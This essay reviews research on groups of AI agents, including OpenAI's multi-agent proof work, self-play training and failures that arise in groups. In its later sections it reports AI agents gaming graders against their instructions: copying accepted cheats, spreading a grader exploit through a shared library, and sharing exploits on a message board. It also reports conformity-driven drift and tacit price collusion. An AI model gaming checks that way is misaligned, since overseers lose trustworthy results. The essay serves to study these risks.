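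People did much of the coordination between groups. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the remaining problems, moved agents to it from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had received this guidance. During the run, the researchers also replaced the model with a version with more training.

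The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into the proof-checking language Lean and verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. With only one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens, the agents spent most of their effort on their own reasoning rather than on talking to one another.

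OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though the internal model's real cost is unknown.

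OpenAI did not report a comparison with a single agent, or with 10,000 agents that could not communicate. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what a large group of agents can do, but it does not show how much the group contributed. The new model might have found the proof with 100 agents, as it did for Euler. Agents working separately might also have found it, given enough attempts, since Lean could have confirmed a correct proof from any of them.

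Comparing the group with a single agent would be hard. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, one agent running at the same speed would need about 100 years to do the same amount of work. The Euler run would be easier to repeat with one agent, because 100 agents working for 50 hours amounts to about seven months for one. OpenAI could also test the value of communication directly by giving two groups of equal size the same problem and letting the agents in only one group exchange messages.

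Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had solved a different version of the Euler problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted the method after learning of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they released it. Whoever is right, the similarity suggests that finding the approach did not require thousands of minds, although applying it to the full problem may have.

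### More speed or more ability?

A month after OpenAI's announcement, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that parallel agents are useful mainly for solving problems faster, rather than for solving harder ones. On harder problems, he argues, the benefit of each additional agent falls very quickly and may disappear. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He also admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusions.

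An analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord gives the diminishing returns a number. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's finding that a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the lone agent, so the group could in theory finish in half the time. In general, Ord estimates that multiplying the number of agents by 10 is worth only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. He expresses this as

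$$\text{equivalent increase in one agent's tokens}=n^{\lambda}$$

where $n$ is the factor by which the number of agents grows. A gain of 3 to 5 times for 10 times the agents puts $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If the same rate held at larger scales, 1,000 agents would be worth between 27 and 125 times one agent's tokens, for 1,000 times the cost. Economists have a similar measure for human researchers, which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people working on the same problem duplicate and obstruct one another's work.

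Ord's figures support Naam on efficiency, but Ord draws a less reassuring conclusion. He had hoped that $\lambda$ would be lower, because that would have made it less likely that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves by working in large numbers. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that $\lambda$ may rise as engineers learn to coordinate agents. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if there is a ceiling on how much work researchers can usefully do in parallel, progress in AI research as a whole will depend partly on how fast new technology raises that ceiling.

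The distinction between speed and ability also becomes less clear in very large projects. If a proof would take one agent a century and a company can wait only a week, the company needs many agents to get the proof, even if one agent could in principle finish it. One agent also might not be able to keep a century's worth of reasoning in order.

Park and colleagues provide the best experimental reply to Naam, because their groups solved problems that separate agents could not. They gave several identical agents the same task and a shared folder, without a leader or fixed roles. Each agent had to claim an approach no other agent had taken. It then recorded its findings, failures and scores where the others could read them. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only if the results were clearly better, and even then to keep one difference. These rules were meant to stop the group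 from settling too early on a poor idea.

One set of tasks came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 25 public games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Park and colleagues counted a game as solved if any agent in the group completed all its levels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved fewer than 1% of games alone. Groups of five that communicated solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching a group of five would have taken 33 separate agents, and matching a group of three would have taken 13.

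In one game, LP85, single agents failed in all 64 attempts, while groups of five succeeded 65% of the time. The groups are very unlikely to have succeeded just by having five chances instead of one. Five separate agents could reach 65% only if each succeeded about 19% of the time, and the chance of 64 failures in a row would then be about one in a million. The agents in a group shared their discoveries about earlier levels, so others could start from there. This meets the condition in Li and colleagues' formula, since the group reliably did what no member had managed alone.

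The overall gain came from four of the 25 games, because the rest were too hard for groups as well. Groups of five still got further than separate agents in 18 games, and in the other seven they fell behind by less than one level on average.

The advantage also appeared outside games. On a task of packing irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle, four communicating agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922 out of 1, compared with 0.893 for the best separate agent and 0.894 for the best earlier result. Another task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises at least 99.4% of a set of handwritten digits. Four communicating agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best program by separate agents and 2,461 for the best by a human.

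In all three tasks, the agents could tell they were making progress when they reached the next level or saw a better score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the feedback may not reliably show which of two partial solutions is better, two communicating agents did no better than the best of two separate ones. Communicating was also a disadvantage when each agent had little compute. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents led until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens, then the groups overtook them. By the end, the groups had used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but matching the groups' results with more separate agents would have taken four to five times as many tokens as the groups used.

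These results answer part of Naam's case. Communication can extend what a given model can do, and the advantage over separate agents grew as the number of agents rose from three to five. But Park and colleagues did not test larger groups, and they expect that returns may diminish beyond five. They also compared groups only with separate agents that each had their own budget, never with one agent that had the budget of all five. Ord's estimate suggests that a single agent would often make better use of those tokens, if it could keep making progress. An Anthropic experiment that Park and colleagues describe does not settle the question either. Coordinated agents found more security flaws in software than separate ones, but they also used more tokens and searched more widely. Where both searched the same code, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw found.

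Better models have so far made a larger difference than better teamwork on ARC-AGI-3. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because the benchmark was difficult for it, and they note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed at it easily. Five cooperating copies of Sonnet 4.6 still failed at 21 of the 25 games.

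## Could a single AI system do the same without others?

On ARC-AGI-3, a better model working alone did what a team of weaker models could not. The most serious objection to the social view is that a developer who can build such a model has little reason to study teams. Many results support this objection. Developers have made single systems far more capable through larger training runs, reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and, more recently, practice on problems that the systems set themselves.

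### A prediction from 2023

In 2023, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues predicted a shortage of data for AI, writing that "the collective output of human culture may become the bottleneck". They expected interacting agents to supply the missing data.

High-quality training data has become scarce and expensive, as predicted, but much of the new data came from a simpler source than a population of agents. A model attempts the same problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the model learns from the successful ones. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs no second learner.

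Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues knew that a lone agent could generate its own data this way, but expected it to settle into a routine and stop learning. A large supply of varied tasks delays this. The shortage of text has therefore become partly a shortage of tasks, and a single system might be able to generate tasks too.

### One network on both sides of the board

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known system to have improved without human examples. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi and learned to play them better than any human.

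AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability $p(a)$ for each possible move $a$, along with a forecast $v$ of the result. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations, concentrating on the moves that keep looking promising. The share of the search that each move receives, $\pi(a)$, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. After the game, the program adjusts the network to reduce

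$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. (The full formula also includes a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large.) The first part improves the forecast, and the second moves the network's first guess towards the result of the search. If the network gave a strong move 10% and the search gave it 60%, training pushes the 10% towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better guess.

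AlphaZero's only opponent was itself. That opponent improved whenever it did, as an autocurriculum requires, but it also had all the same weaknesses.

Environments can adapt to a learner as well. POET, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, trains simulated walkers on obstacle courses. It makes new courses by altering old ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues count such environments as autocurricula, even though the courses have no goals of their own.

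### Language models that make their own practice

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to play both sides of three simple games: noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and a negotiation game. The reward depended only on the result of each game. After 400 training steps on games alone, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, averaged 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7%.

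The model benefited from training against an opponent that changed. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it went from losing every game to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning scores levelled off. In self-play, it won about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training, and its reasoning kept improving for longer.

The gains were much smaller for models that already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 1.4. Some of the base model's larger gain may therefore have come from abilities it already had but rarely used.

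Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without the opponent. Their model writes short programs and then solves puzzles about them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct a program from examples. Python runs the programs and checks the answers. The model also receives a reward for setting each task, which depends on the share of its attempts that succeed, $\bar r$:

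$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A task earns 0.875 if the model solves it in one attempt out of eight, 0.5 if the model solves it half the time, and nothing if it is trivial or impossible.

The researchers gave a coding model with 7 billion parameters one example, a program that returns its input. Starting from that example, the model raised its average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had practised on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics score improved most, from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it practised only on code.

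Wei and colleagues applied the same idea to real software. Their model damages a working program and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The same model then tries to repair the program, and its failed repairs become new bugs to fix. The model gained 10.4 and 7.8 points on two standard tests of software repair, and throughout training it outperformed a model that learned from human bug reports. But when the researchers simply asked for bugs, it made superficial one-line changes, so they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes recorded in a project's history.

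These experiments show that a system can generate useful practice without a population of different learners. In each case, however, the measure of success came from the rules of a game, a Python interpreter, or a set of software tests, not from the model's own judgment.

### When a model learns from its own output

Without such a check, training a model on its own output tends to make the output less varied. Researchers call this model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a process in which successive models lose the variety of the original data.

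Suppose one sentence in 1,000 of human writing contains a certain rare word, and a model trained on that writing produces 1,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the word is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If none does, a successor that learns only from those sentences will never use it. Common words survive for much longer, but the overall variety also shrinks. If each model simply reproduces sentences in the proportions in which it saw them, and $D_t$ is the chance that two random sentences from generation $t$ differ, then on average

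$$D_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac1n\right)D_t$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences that each generation passes on. Real models generalise instead of repeating sentences, so this is a simplification, but it explains why the rare material goes first. Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents the loss, because the rare word is then always there to learn from.

A checker removes mistakes but does not restore variety. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's choices became more predictable as it trained with the Absolute Zero method, but stayed more varied when the researchers stopped training it as the task-setter.

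R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no outside checker. One copy of a model sets questions, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Its accuracy on mathematics problems it had not trained on peaked in the fourth round and began a sustained decline in the ninth.

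To find out why, they trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it was at predicting the next round's. In the ideal case, where the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, the difference is

$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$. The first term measures how far the text has moved since the previous round, and $H$ measures its variety. $C_t$ reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked. $C_t$ can be zero either because a round repeats the previous one or because a loss of variety cancels out whatever is new.

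This result supports the idea that a system left to itself runs out of things to learn. It also complicates the data claim, because R-Zero has the recommended setup of two learners that adapt to each other, and they ran out too. Both began as copies of the same model, so neither had anything new to teach the other.

A model that trains on problems it writes itself needs a check on the problems as well as the answers. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, where a computer can verify every proof. One copy of the model proposed simpler versions of theorems that another copy had not yet proved. When the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, its problems became bloated, and more than 80% of them ended in alternatives joined by "or". The researchers therefore had a third copy mark each problem for relevance and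 clarity. After 200 rounds, this 7-billion-parameter system had solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a model almost 100 times larger solved in four attempts at each.

All of the smaller model's training had been on those theorems, though, and it generated 6.3 million pieces of text, about 1,900 per theorem. The researchers had also written the marking rules themselves, after reading generated problems and noting their faults.

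Other researchers found the same weak point. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a strict filter on which tasks enter training kept self-play stable under every reward tested, and no reward prevented collapse without it. Several successors reintroduce outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the task-setter a few human examples. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards tasks that push the model in the same direction as a fixed set of problems with known solutions. This reward outperformed Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that games avoid much of this trouble because their rules limit what a player can do, whereas no comparable rules prevent a task-setter from asking pointless questions.

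Most of these experiments used small models. *Tool-R0* (2026), which applies self-play to software tool use, reports that weaker models levelled off within a few rounds, while stronger ones improved more slowly but for longer. The early plateaus are therefore a poor guide to what the largest systems can do.

### Is a language model one mind or a library?

One reply to the objection is that even a single language model draws on the work of many people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are a technology for using information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and are not primarily intelligent agents.

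The reply fits the "zero data" experiments well. Before Absolute Zero began, its model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. The gain also grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Wei and colleagues illustrate the point by imagining someone who could only type commands into Python. That person might learn everything about the language, but could not discover what programmers know from building real software.

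This convincingly defends the origin claim, at least for language models. It gives much weaker support to the design claim, because a model that has absorbed human culture can then use it alone, like the surgeon on the island. The reply also does not apply to AlphaZero, which surpassed human players without learning from any human games.

The comparison with a library doesn't explain how Bailey and colleagues' model learned to prove theorems that it could not prove before, since a library contains only what is already in its books. Markets are a better comparison because they produce prices that nobody had written down. Farrell and Shalizi, who restated the view in *AI as Social Technology* in 2026, call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motives, but a system does not need its own motives to solve new problems.

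### Do reasoning models argue with themselves?

Evans and colleagues make the bolder claim that a reasoning model contains "a community conversation". Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both papers, and Evans also co-wrote the article on cultural technology.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to six models. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four "conversational" behaviours in the working: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

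Longer working has more room for all four, so the researchers controlled for its length:

$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta_m+\gamma\log L_{ij}+\mu_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ records whether a behaviour occurs in answer $j$ to problem $i$, $L_{ij}$ is the number of words, and $\mu_i$ allows for differences between problems. The constant $\alpha$ is a baseline, $\beta_m$ is the remaining difference between model $m$ and the model it is compared with, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the variation the formula doesn't explain. DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely to answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training. It was also 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile perspectives. QwQ-32B was also 29.3 points more likely to show conflict than its counterpart, but Kim and colleagues list no such increase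 for DeepSeek-R1.

They then tested whether this style of working improves the answers. They used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into 32,768 features and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They amplified it in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, but fell to 23.8% when they suppressed the feature instead.

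Most of that gain seems specific to the chosen feature. Randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than randomly chosen non-conversational ones. Amplifying surprise also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, but people do this kind of checking alone as well as in groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns more generally that a supposed reasoning feature may respond only to a cue word such as "wait". Amplifying such a feature makes the model write the cue more often, which can lead to more reflective text even if the feature does not represent reasoning.

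The training experiment used the same kind of puzzle and rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B only for correct answers in the right format. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Conversational behaviours became more common without being rewarded directly, though shifts of perspective declined after about step 160.

The researchers also prepared some models with 500 solutions written as dialogues between characters, and others with single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen models prepared with dialogues reached 38%, compared with 28% for those prepared with monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures at step 150 were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model without either preparation eventually caught up with the one prepared with dialogues, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

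The two sets of solutions may differ in more than the number of voices. In the paper's sample dialogue, the characters hit a dead end, notice it and try again, while the sample monologue goes straight to the answer and verifies it. The examples of recovering from mistakes, rather than the multiple voices, could have helped. Testing single-voice solutions with just as many dead ends would separate the two explanations.

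The labelling method is another weak point. Gemini's counts of the four behaviours agreed fairly well with a human rater's, scoring 0.63 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and better with those of another model, GPT-5.2. An independent commentary, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, takes this as a sign that the researchers found something real, but considers the meaning of the finding less clear. Agreement between the raters cannot show what the finding means, because they all used the same definitions. Those definitions count a remark such as "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but people write similar things when they correct their own sums.

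Gemini also estimated how many voices each piece of working contained. To test these estimates, the researchers removed the speakers' names from 1,196 public debates and asked Gemini how many people were talking. Its estimates followed the true numbers closely, with a correlation of 0.86. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not show how often Gemini finds several voices in one person's writing. A better test would include writing by one person, such as a mathematician's rough notes.

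Kim and colleagues repeated parts of the training experiment with political headlines and with Llama, but an independent replication with different definitions would be stronger evidence. They decline "to take sides" on whether the model's written reasoning records a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion. Their experiments make a reasonable case that a model reasons better when it questions and corrects itself, but they do not establish that the model contains a community.

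### What would count against the social view?

Evans and colleagues regard all sound reasoning as social, even when one mind does it alone. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues include self-play and adaptive environments among their social mechanisms, and Farrell and colleagues regard the models themselves as social technology. If all of this counts as social, the social view would be a way of describing intelligence and could not be wrong. No language model could be evidence against it, because whatever a model can do, it must have learned from people, from itself or from an environment that reacted to it.

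One way to make it testable again is to ask what other individuals contribute in the theories behind it. In Humphrey's account of primates, companions have interests of their own. In Henrich's account of culture, they have skills that the learner lacks. Self-play provides only the first of these, because the two copies of a network have opposing goals but the same knowledge. Inner debate provides neither, because the voices in a model's reasoning share one goal, one memory and one network. It is therefore reasonable to count self-play as a limited form of social learning, but not inner debate.

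Researchers can test whether a self-play partner's learning matters by freezing the partner and seeing whether the learner still improves as much. Two such tests have supported the social view. Liu and colleagues' model levelled off against fixed opponents, and Bailey and colleagues' model quickly exhausted the problems from a task-setter that had stopped learning. A harder test would replace the partner with a simple rule that raises the difficulty as the learner improves. If the rule worked equally well, the learner would need challenges that adapt, but not another learner.

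Researchers could test inner debate differently, by removing conversations from a model's original training text and then repeating the reinforcement learning. If the model reasoned just as well without apparent voices, the voices would be a habit picked up from human writing.

The four claims would fail in different ways.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Origin | An agent acquires abilities as broad as a person's without human data or other learners. |
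| Data | A learner with fixed tasks, or with tasks chosen by a simple rule, keeps improving for as long as one whose partners also learn. |
| Group | Single agents with the same computing budget match groups on every kind of task. |
| Design | Systems trained and tested alone do just as well among people and other systems that react to them. |

AlphaZero comes closest to meeting the first condition, but only in three board games and only if playing against itself does not count as interacting with others. The systems with much broader abilities all began by training on human text.

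## What can go wrong in groups whose members behave well alone?

If some abilities belong to groups, some faults may too. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million because each kept adjusting its price to the other's. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, while the other relies on its better reviews to charge 25% more. Either rule gives a sensible price if the rival's price is fixed, but together they multiply the price by about 1.24 every round, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds.

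This is a fault of the group, because neither rule does any harm alone. The remedy is to change how the programs interact, for example by capping the price. In other cases, one agent does something that would be wrong whatever the others did, and being in a group only exposes the weakness. Its developer can then retrain it. Since a group's behaviour always comes from its members' policies, the practical question is whether any member acted wrongly, given its knowledge and instructions.

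### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and whether we want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but pursue it in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where we want competition, such as between rival shops.

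Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each would have done well among drivers from its own country, so more training in local rules would not help. The drivers need a common rule, or a way to find out which rule the other is following.

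Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user well, but if everyone had such an assistant, the restaurants would be fully booked and half empty. A more obedient assistant would make the problem worse, whereas a charge for late cancellations would fix it. They conclude that "alignment is not enough", because agents that each do what their users want can still produce a disaster together.

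### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how it passes between agents in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. A typical cheat was a program that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

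Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' earlier programs and which ones the system had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave only weak protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file (34%) cheated anyway. Other experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, changed one thing at a time:

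| What Vaid added | Share cheating without it | Share cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the file | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| One honest agent's warning about an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings about an unlabelled cheat | 76% | 2.5% |

Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

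Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents stayed honest, and nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because some problems were easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. But almost no agents in large teams cheated when they couldn't see anyone else's work, so seeing other agents' work clearly mattered.

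The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour. That is true of tests in which an agent never sees anyone else's work, but in many of these experiments the "team" was a file Vaid had prepared, and a tester could show the same file to a single agent. All 84 agents cheated when the file presented the accepted cheat as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 cheated when it presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. This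 probably explains the 44% in the first row of the table.

These results point mainly to a weakness in individual agents. Every agent had instructions not to cheat, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If so, the remedy is to train agents to follow the rule even when they see others get away with breaking it. One good result does not prove that a model has learned this, though. Vaid cites another experiment, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

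The group still determines how far the weakness spreads. Suppose each new cheater has five neighbours besides the one it copied. If each neighbour has a 15% chance of copying the cheat, ten cheaters lead to 7.5 more on average, and the cheating dies out. At 25%, they lead to 12.5 more, and it spreads. A test of single agents could measure either percentage, but the tester would also need to know the number of neighbours to predict whether the cheating will spread. On this reading, the remedies are to show agents less of one another's unchecked work and, as Vaid suggests, to accept programs only after they pass hidden tests.

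A less staged case, at Google DeepMind, shows a group fault more clearly. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 open mathematics problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it had spread through a shared library, and the group had "solved" the other 34. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that 14% of the agents cheated, against instructions, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Vaid notes that the agents that reported it had no tools to stop it. Better training could have made the agents that cheated more honest, but those that reported them had already behaved well. They needed someone to act on their reports, or the power to act themselves.

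Groups can also get too much of the blame for their members' bad behavior. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents at OpenAI that picked up exploits from one another on a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have corrupted one another less than the spread of exploits suggests.

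### When discussion changes minds

Agents can also influence one another without breaking any rule. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents running on one of four small models. The agents either answered a mathematics problem with two options or responded to a political statement, such as "Billionaires should not exist in a just society". For the statements, each agent spoke for a different persona with its own background and politics. Over eight rounds, the agents gave a gut answer, sent their neighbours a two-sentence argument and read the arguments they received. The prompt described some neighbours as sources the agent tended to agree with and others as sources it tended to disagree with.

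Discussion improved accuracy on the mathematics problems. With all four models, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a correct one than the reverse. On the political statements, groups using three of the models drifted to the right. The share of groups that leaned right rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, while for Llama it stayed near 53%.

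To explain these changes, El and colleagues treat each answer as a compromise between an agent's own leaning and the pressure from its neighbours. The probability that agent $i$ agrees with a statement is

$$P_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}},\qquad h_i=\beta\sum_j J_{ij}s_j+g_i$$

Here $s_j$ is $+1$ if neighbour $j$ agrees and $-1$ if it disagrees. $J_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a friendly neighbour, $-1$ for an unfriendly one and 0 if the two agents are not connected. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of social pressure, and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning. If $\beta=1$ and an agent has four neighbours, all friendly, three of whom agree, the sum is 2, so an agent with no leaning agrees 88% of the time. An agent with a leaning of $-1$ would agree 27% of the time alone, but with these neighbours it agrees 73% of the time.

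Agreement therefore leads to more agreement, as it did among the agents that could see everyone's choices. In these experiments too, the agents became more decided as they talked.

The researchers then estimated the pull of friendly and unfriendly neighbours separately. Friendly neighbours had a strong pull. Unfriendly neighbours also had a slight pull in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, although they should have pushed agents away. This helps explain why groups tended towards consensus instead of splitting into two camps. On mathematics, neighbours with the right answer had a stronger pull than neighbours with the wrong one, perhaps because they gave better reasons. The fitted rule predicted agents' next answers with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

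Because the rule describes individuals, the political drift may start with a weakness in each agent, such as finding right-leaning arguments more persuasive than equally good left-leaning ones. A tester could check this by showing one agent a balanced set of messages, and a developer could then train the imbalance away. Asking the agent for its opinion would not reveal the imbalance, since most GPT-4o-mini groups started on the left and still moved right.

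Interaction can then magnify the imbalance, as it did in the naming game. Groups of Llama agents drifted towards one of the two answer options regardless of its content, and the share choosing the other fell from 39% to 16%. Making agents less responsive to one another would limit this but also lose the gains in mathematics. Collecting private answers before the discussion or ending it after fewer rounds may work better. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* similarly suggests temporarily hiding the overall balance of bets in prediction markets, which could discourage agents from following early bets.

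The experiment probably exaggerates how easily agents change their minds, because El and colleagues chose questions on which the agents' answers varied most and did not let the agents reason before answering. They also measured drift on only 12 political statements. But De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, that conformity can misalign a population even when developers have aligned each model individually.

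### High prices without an agreement

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high are breaking the law in most countries. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would keep prices high without an agreement. Two agents set prices for competing firms over many periods. Each saw both prices and its own sales, but they could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. Neither knew that its competitor was a computer program.

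The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist running both would have. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

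An agent might avoid cutting its price because its rival would then do the same. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $100 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns $180 on the first day, but the rival then cuts its own price, and each earns $40 a day from then on. Compared with keeping its price high, the first station is $20 ahead after two days and $40 behind after three. If both stations expect this, both keep their prices high without discussing it.

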